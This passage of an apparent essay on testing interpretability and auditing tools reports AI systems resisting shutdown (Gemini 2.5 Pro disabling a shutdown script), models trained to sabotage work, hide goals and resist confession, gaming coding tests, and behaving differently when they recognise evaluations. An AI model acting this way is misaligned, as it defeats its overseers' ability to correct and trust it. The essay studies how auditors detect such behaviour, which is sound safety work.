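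Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain this small could easily be due to chance or to a second look at the question. They acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. Some explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic. The explanations in the study were the model's own accounts of its answers, not readings of its internals, but a fluent description of an activation could mislead people in the same way.

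The language models that Hong and Roth used as judges gained much more from explanations, about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Some of this gain may have come from answering more often, since the judges could apparently decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The close match that Paulo and Belrose found on the intruder test therefore doesn't carry over to predicting a model's answers.

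### Why ratings can't replace a prediction test

A satisfaction score measures whether people liked a tool, and a usability score measures how easily they could operate it. Neither requires them to know anything about the model. Asking people to rate their own understanding is more relevant, but they have to do it without seeing the right answers. If an explanation is convincing and wrong, it will raise their rating and lower their accuracy, and a study that collects only the rating will miss the drop in accuracy.

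Ratings can be too high, as with Hong and Roth's volunteers and perhaps the PatchLens users, or too low. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people disagreed widely about whether synthetic images were intuitive, even though the images clearly helped them choose. A designer who relied on those opinions might have discarded something useful.

Confidence sometimes tracks accuracy. Borowski's participants were more confident with photographs, which did help them more. But researchers can tell whether confidence tracks accuracy only by measuring both, which is easy to do by asking for a confidence rating with each prediction. If people are right on only 65% of the answers they call certain, the tool has made them overconfident, whatever its average score.

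Usability questionnaires are still worth including because they can help explain a poor result. For example, people may fail to understand an explanation because they couldn't find the right button. Eidt and Feldhus list their reliance on subjective ratings and short sessions as a limitation of the ELIA study, and call for studies of longer use in professional settings.

### How many people to test

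Suppose that people predict correctly 60% of the time without a tool, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. Each person belongs to one group and answers one question. The usual standards are a 5% two-sided test, which finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

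$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1 = 0.60$, $p_2 = 0.75$, and $\bar p = 0.675$ is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% test and the 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.662 + 0.84 \times 0.654)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 152$$

The study therefore needs 304 people in total. Detecting a rise from 60% to only 65% would take nearly 1,500 people per group.

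Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people, but 20 answers from one person are worth less than one answer each from 20 people. Someone who is good at the task will tend to get most of the questions right. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, and each person answers $m$ questions, the number of people per group becomes

$$n_m = n \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

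| Questions per person | People per group if $\rho = 0.1$ | People per group if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 5 | 43 | 67 |
| 20 | 23 | 51 |
| 100 | 17 | 47 |

Most of the saving comes from the first 20 questions. After that, people get tired and more questions save little. A pilot study can give a rough estimate of $\rho$.

The formula doesn't account for differences between features. If all 20 questions concern the same feature, the study shows only whether the tool helps with that feature, however many people take part. For each network and type of reference image, Zimmermann and colleagues had at least 63 people each answer 40 questions about different units, so that 30 people saw each of 84 units. The analysis should also allow an explanation's benefit to vary between features.

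### What a dozen experts can show

Tools for auditors or interpretability researchers may have only a few suitable testers. Splitting 12 experts into two equal groups and asking each expert a single question would be almost useless. Even if all six experts with the tool answered correctly and only three of the six without it did, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

It is much better to have every expert work both with and without the tool, on different features, because differences in skill between experts then matter less. Suppose each expert answers 20 questions in each condition, and the tool raises accuracy from 60% to 75% on average. If the benefit varies between experts with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a study with 12 experts has about a 75% chance of detecting it. Half the experts should start with the tool and half without it, and each feature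 should be tested in both conditions by different experts, so that practice and easy questions don't favour either condition.

A simpler analysis is to count how many experts did better with the tool. If the tool made no difference, 10 or more of the 12 would do better in the same condition only about 4% of the time. Nine out of 12 would not be convincing, since a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time.

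A small study can also reveal problems with the interface. A difficulty that affects one user in four has a 97% chance of appearing at least once among 12 users. Showing that a problem is rare takes many more people, because even if all 12 experts succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A study of a dozen experts can therefore detect a large benefit or a common fault, but it can't show that a tool is safe to rely on or that it works as well as a simpler one.

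### Running the test

A pilot study should first check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. In Hong and Roth's study, people answered one type of follow-up question correctly 82% of the time before they saw an explanation, which left little room for improvement. On another type they scored 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so something in the questions systematically misled them.

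The researcher should then write down the main measure, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people before collecting any data. Exclusion rules can remove much of the data, so a researcher who chose them after seeing the results could change the outcome without meaning to. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected more than 57,000 responses, over 40% of the total. They included five obvious questions in each session to catch people who weren't paying attention, and also removed those who answered too quickly or took part more than once.

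Registering predictions beforehand also makes a surprising result more credible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered a prediction that the displays would affect people's ability to correct mistakes, without predicting which display would work better. When people did worse with clear displays, the researchers ran further experiments to find out why, and labelled the analyses they thought of only afterwards.

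## Testing whether the tool helps people find faults

People who can predict a model's answers may still miss a fault that nobody has pointed out to them. An auditor has to find such faults without knowing what they are or whether there are any. An auditor's tool is hard to test because an ordinary model comes with no list of its faults, so nobody can tell how many the auditor missed.

Researchers can test a tool by planting a fault in a model, training it to have a particular flaw or hidden goal. They then give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is and compare how well they find it with different tools. The main measure is the share of investigators who describe the fault accurately enough for a judge to accept their answer. Researchers should also record how long the investigators took and how often they reported a fault that wasn't there. Measuring these false alarms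 requires including some models with no planted fault, so that investigators who call every model faulty don't appear accurate.

### Keeping the test honest

Investigators shouldn't know which models contain a planted fault, and whoever judges their reports shouldn't know which tool they used. Technical traces can also reveal a fault. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for planted faults using a calculator that returned each model's predictions. The researchers had added the faults inside the calculator, so they kept its error messages from exposing them, checked that its replies had the same form for models with and without faults, and read every call that tried to look inside it. A human investigator might likewise discover a fault from a file name or a training log.

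One group should work without the tool, but with the same models, time limit and basic access as everyone else. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with an AI auditor that had to guess a secret word. In one condition the auditor received a prompt and the model's response, and in another it received the same material plus words that a tool had extracted from the model. Such a comparison is harder to arrange with people, because they usually learn a tool through a tutorial, which may suggest where to look. The group without the tool should therefore spend the same amount of time practising with the access it has.

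Another group should use the best simple method available, such as searching the training data or trying many varied prompts. A tool can be better than nothing and still do worse than a simpler method, as synthetic images did worse than plain photographs.

### People looking for triggers in an image network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained an image-recognition network to make 12 specific mistakes, each set off by a trigger in the image. A smiley-face sticker made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a real fork in the picture made it answer "cicada" 31% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, for example by giving it the texture of elephant skin.

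Nine tools then produced images intended to reveal the triggers. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the images from one tool, and a tenth group of 100 saw all of them. For each mistake, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. None of the tools helped people find the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. The group that saw all the images did best, though not by a significant margin.

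Images made for individual neurons inside the network were less useful than images made for the output neuron for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that looking at several separately also turns up irrelevant features. They also tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision, most of which struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even on images that contained the trigger.

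These are poor results on what was probably an easy test. A real auditor has no list of eight options to choose from, and Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations. The 12.5% baseline also assumes random guessing. No group answered without seeing the images, so people may have been able to guess some triggers more often than that.

### The 2025 auditing game

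In 2025, Marks and colleagues applied the test to a language model with a hidden goal, the one that added chocolate to recipes to get high scores from reward models. They trained it partly on documents that described this behaviour, then trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its goal, because the audit would be too easy if the model revealed the goal when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and three found the hidden goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Several methods were useful on this model. One was to have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since it had learned to hide the goal only when writing as the assistant. Sparse autoencoders could also expose the goal. But Marks later wrote in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good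 baseline. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools is easier than his team had realised.

The game showed that investigators can uncover a hidden goal of this kind, but not how much any one tool contributed. Each team's result also depended on its members' skill, what they had access to and everything else they tried. Measuring one tool's effect would have required many comparable teams, with the tool randomly assigned to some of them. Even the overall success rate is very uncertain, because three successes among four teams are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and that rate would apply only to this model.

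Nobody can repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore had AI agents audit the same model. Researchers later also used that model to test natural language autoencoders.

### A human audit that included clean models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on five models. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign. An AI agent put all five through simulated situations and wrote reports. One human auditor then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

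The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Only one saboteur stood out in the agent's reports and average scores. For the other two, the agent had produced transcripts in which the model sabotaged a task or stated its intention to do so, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An auditing interface should therefore lead people to the worst individual cases as well as showing averages.

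The auditor raised no false alarms on the two benign models, even though they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models and showed some real warning signs. But two models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also did not try to hide. The experiment had no comparison group, so it tests the whole process rather than any one tool.

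### AI investigators on 56 models

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on many planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they used two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

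The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. Each condition had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
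| User messages written by the model, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but the agent did slightly worse with them on models with the stronger training against confession.

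A study needs a group with the best simple method, because a tool can look impressive when compared only with a weak one. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 when a second AI supplied varied first words for the model's answers.

The scoring gives full marks to an agent that makes nine false accusations and one correct one, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a tool increases false alarms.

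### Tools that work alone but don't help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by running it on a model and having a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons for this gap.

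Agents often underused their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue raw text, they never did. A tool could also distract them. Agents with Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and used many of those questions to follow up ideas from the reports. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads.

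The third reason is that agents had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

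These results come from a small AI model, and nobody has measured the same gap in people. An experienced auditor might have followed up the programming clue, but people can also ignore a tool or follow its false leads. Scoring a tool's output therefore can't replace testing the tool with its intended users. The second AI's success suggests trying an interface that runs a varied set of probes itself instead of waiting for the user to think of them.

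### Planted faults may be too easy

A planted fault can leave unusual traces. If a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, the word may show up in its activations during a conversation about something else, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. Faults that arise on their own often have causes in the prompt, where nothing looks out of place.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected faults of this second kind from ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". AI agents then had to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour.

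Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped on planted faults, but they did not help here. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. Karvonen and colleagues let agents read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment the agents were meant to predict. The result therefore doesn't cover steering or patching.

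### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that researchers should judge their methods by results on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test directly yet. Nanda and colleagues suggest asking whether success on the task would convince you that you were closer to the goal. Finding a goal planted in a model can pass this test, but in their view lower reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder doesn't, because nobody knows what a given improvement lets people do.

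In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests because it often recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

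The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of its own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they could explain the behaviour without examining its activations.

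An earlier progress update by the same team contains the negative results behind this advice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe uses the whole activation $h$, while a sparse probe uses only a small set $S$ of sparse autoencoder features:

$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) \qquad p_{\text{sparse}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(h) + b\Big)$$

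Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the request is harmful, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The team tested both probes on new datasets and new tricks for disguising harmful requests. The linear probe was almost perfect. Sparse probes with five or more features nearly matched it on familiar data but did worse on the new data. The team had expected the sparse probe to do better there, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns.

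The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect accidental patterns like this about as well.

Marks objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect dictionary of features might not make a sparse classifier generalise better. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may rely on. The objection is reasonable and matters for anyone building an interface, because the original experiment didn't require anyone to understand anything. But it doesn't make sparse autoencoders a practical way to detect harmful requests.

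### Hypotheses that a fixed task doesn't score

A fixed task starts with a known question, but defenders of exploratory tools say these tools are mainly useful for suggesting questions nobody had thought of. Nanda and colleagues largely agree. They credit sparse autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they know about a person or thing, and they recommend other methods mainly when researchers already know what to study. They also accept that undirected curiosity may lead to bigger breakthroughs, but want researchers to check regularly that it is producing something testable.

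Karvonen and colleagues doubt that hypotheses are scarce. They took four odd behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain, including Claude's replies in Russian to English prompts. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This suggests that identifying the correct explanation is harder than proposing it.

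This argument works best when someone has already noticed the behaviour. A tool can also flag a strange transcript among thousands that nobody would otherwise have read, and Karvonen and colleagues accept this use. They tested only four published cases, and the causes of less tractable behaviours may be harder to guess.

To score exploration directly, researchers could ask investigators with and without the tool to write down their hypotheses before running any experiments. The researchers would add guesses from a language model that had seen only the behaviour of the model under study, then have other people test every hypothesis without knowing its source. The tool would get credit for each correct hypothesis that only its users had listed.

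### Twelve successes against eight

Suppose that 20 investigators use a tool and 12 find the planted fault, while only 8 of another 20 find it without the tool. The uplift is

$$U = \frac{12}{20} - \frac{8}{20} = 0.20$$

The approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{20}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.30$$

The tool's true effect on the success rate could be anywhere from −10 to +50 percentage points, so it might slightly hinder investigators or help them a lot. Even if the tool made no difference, one group would have at least four more successes than the other about a third of the time. The study would need about 97 investigators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 60%.

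A larger study could still mislead if everyone investigated the same model. In AuditBench, average success across the tools ranged from 22% to 51% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models, and tools that helped on the easy models often hurt on the hard ones. Even a reliable gain of 20 points wouldn't justify the tool if a third group did as well using a good set of prompts instead.

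Comparing average finishing times can make a good tool look slow, because investigators who never find the fault have no finishing time and are left out. If the tool helps four people solve a case they would otherwise have given up on, those four will probably finish late and raise their group's average. Plotting how many people in each group have succeeded after each hour is better.

False alarms can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that investigators also examine clean models and wrongly flag 30% of them with the tool, compared with 10% without it. If 10 of every 100 models an auditor receives are faulty, the results would be:

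| | Faulty models found | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 6 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 18% |
| Without the tool | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 31% |

With the tool, the auditor finds two more faulty models but also raises 18 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a missed fault could be catastrophic and each alarm takes an hour to check. If each takes a week, the auditor might find more faults without the tool.
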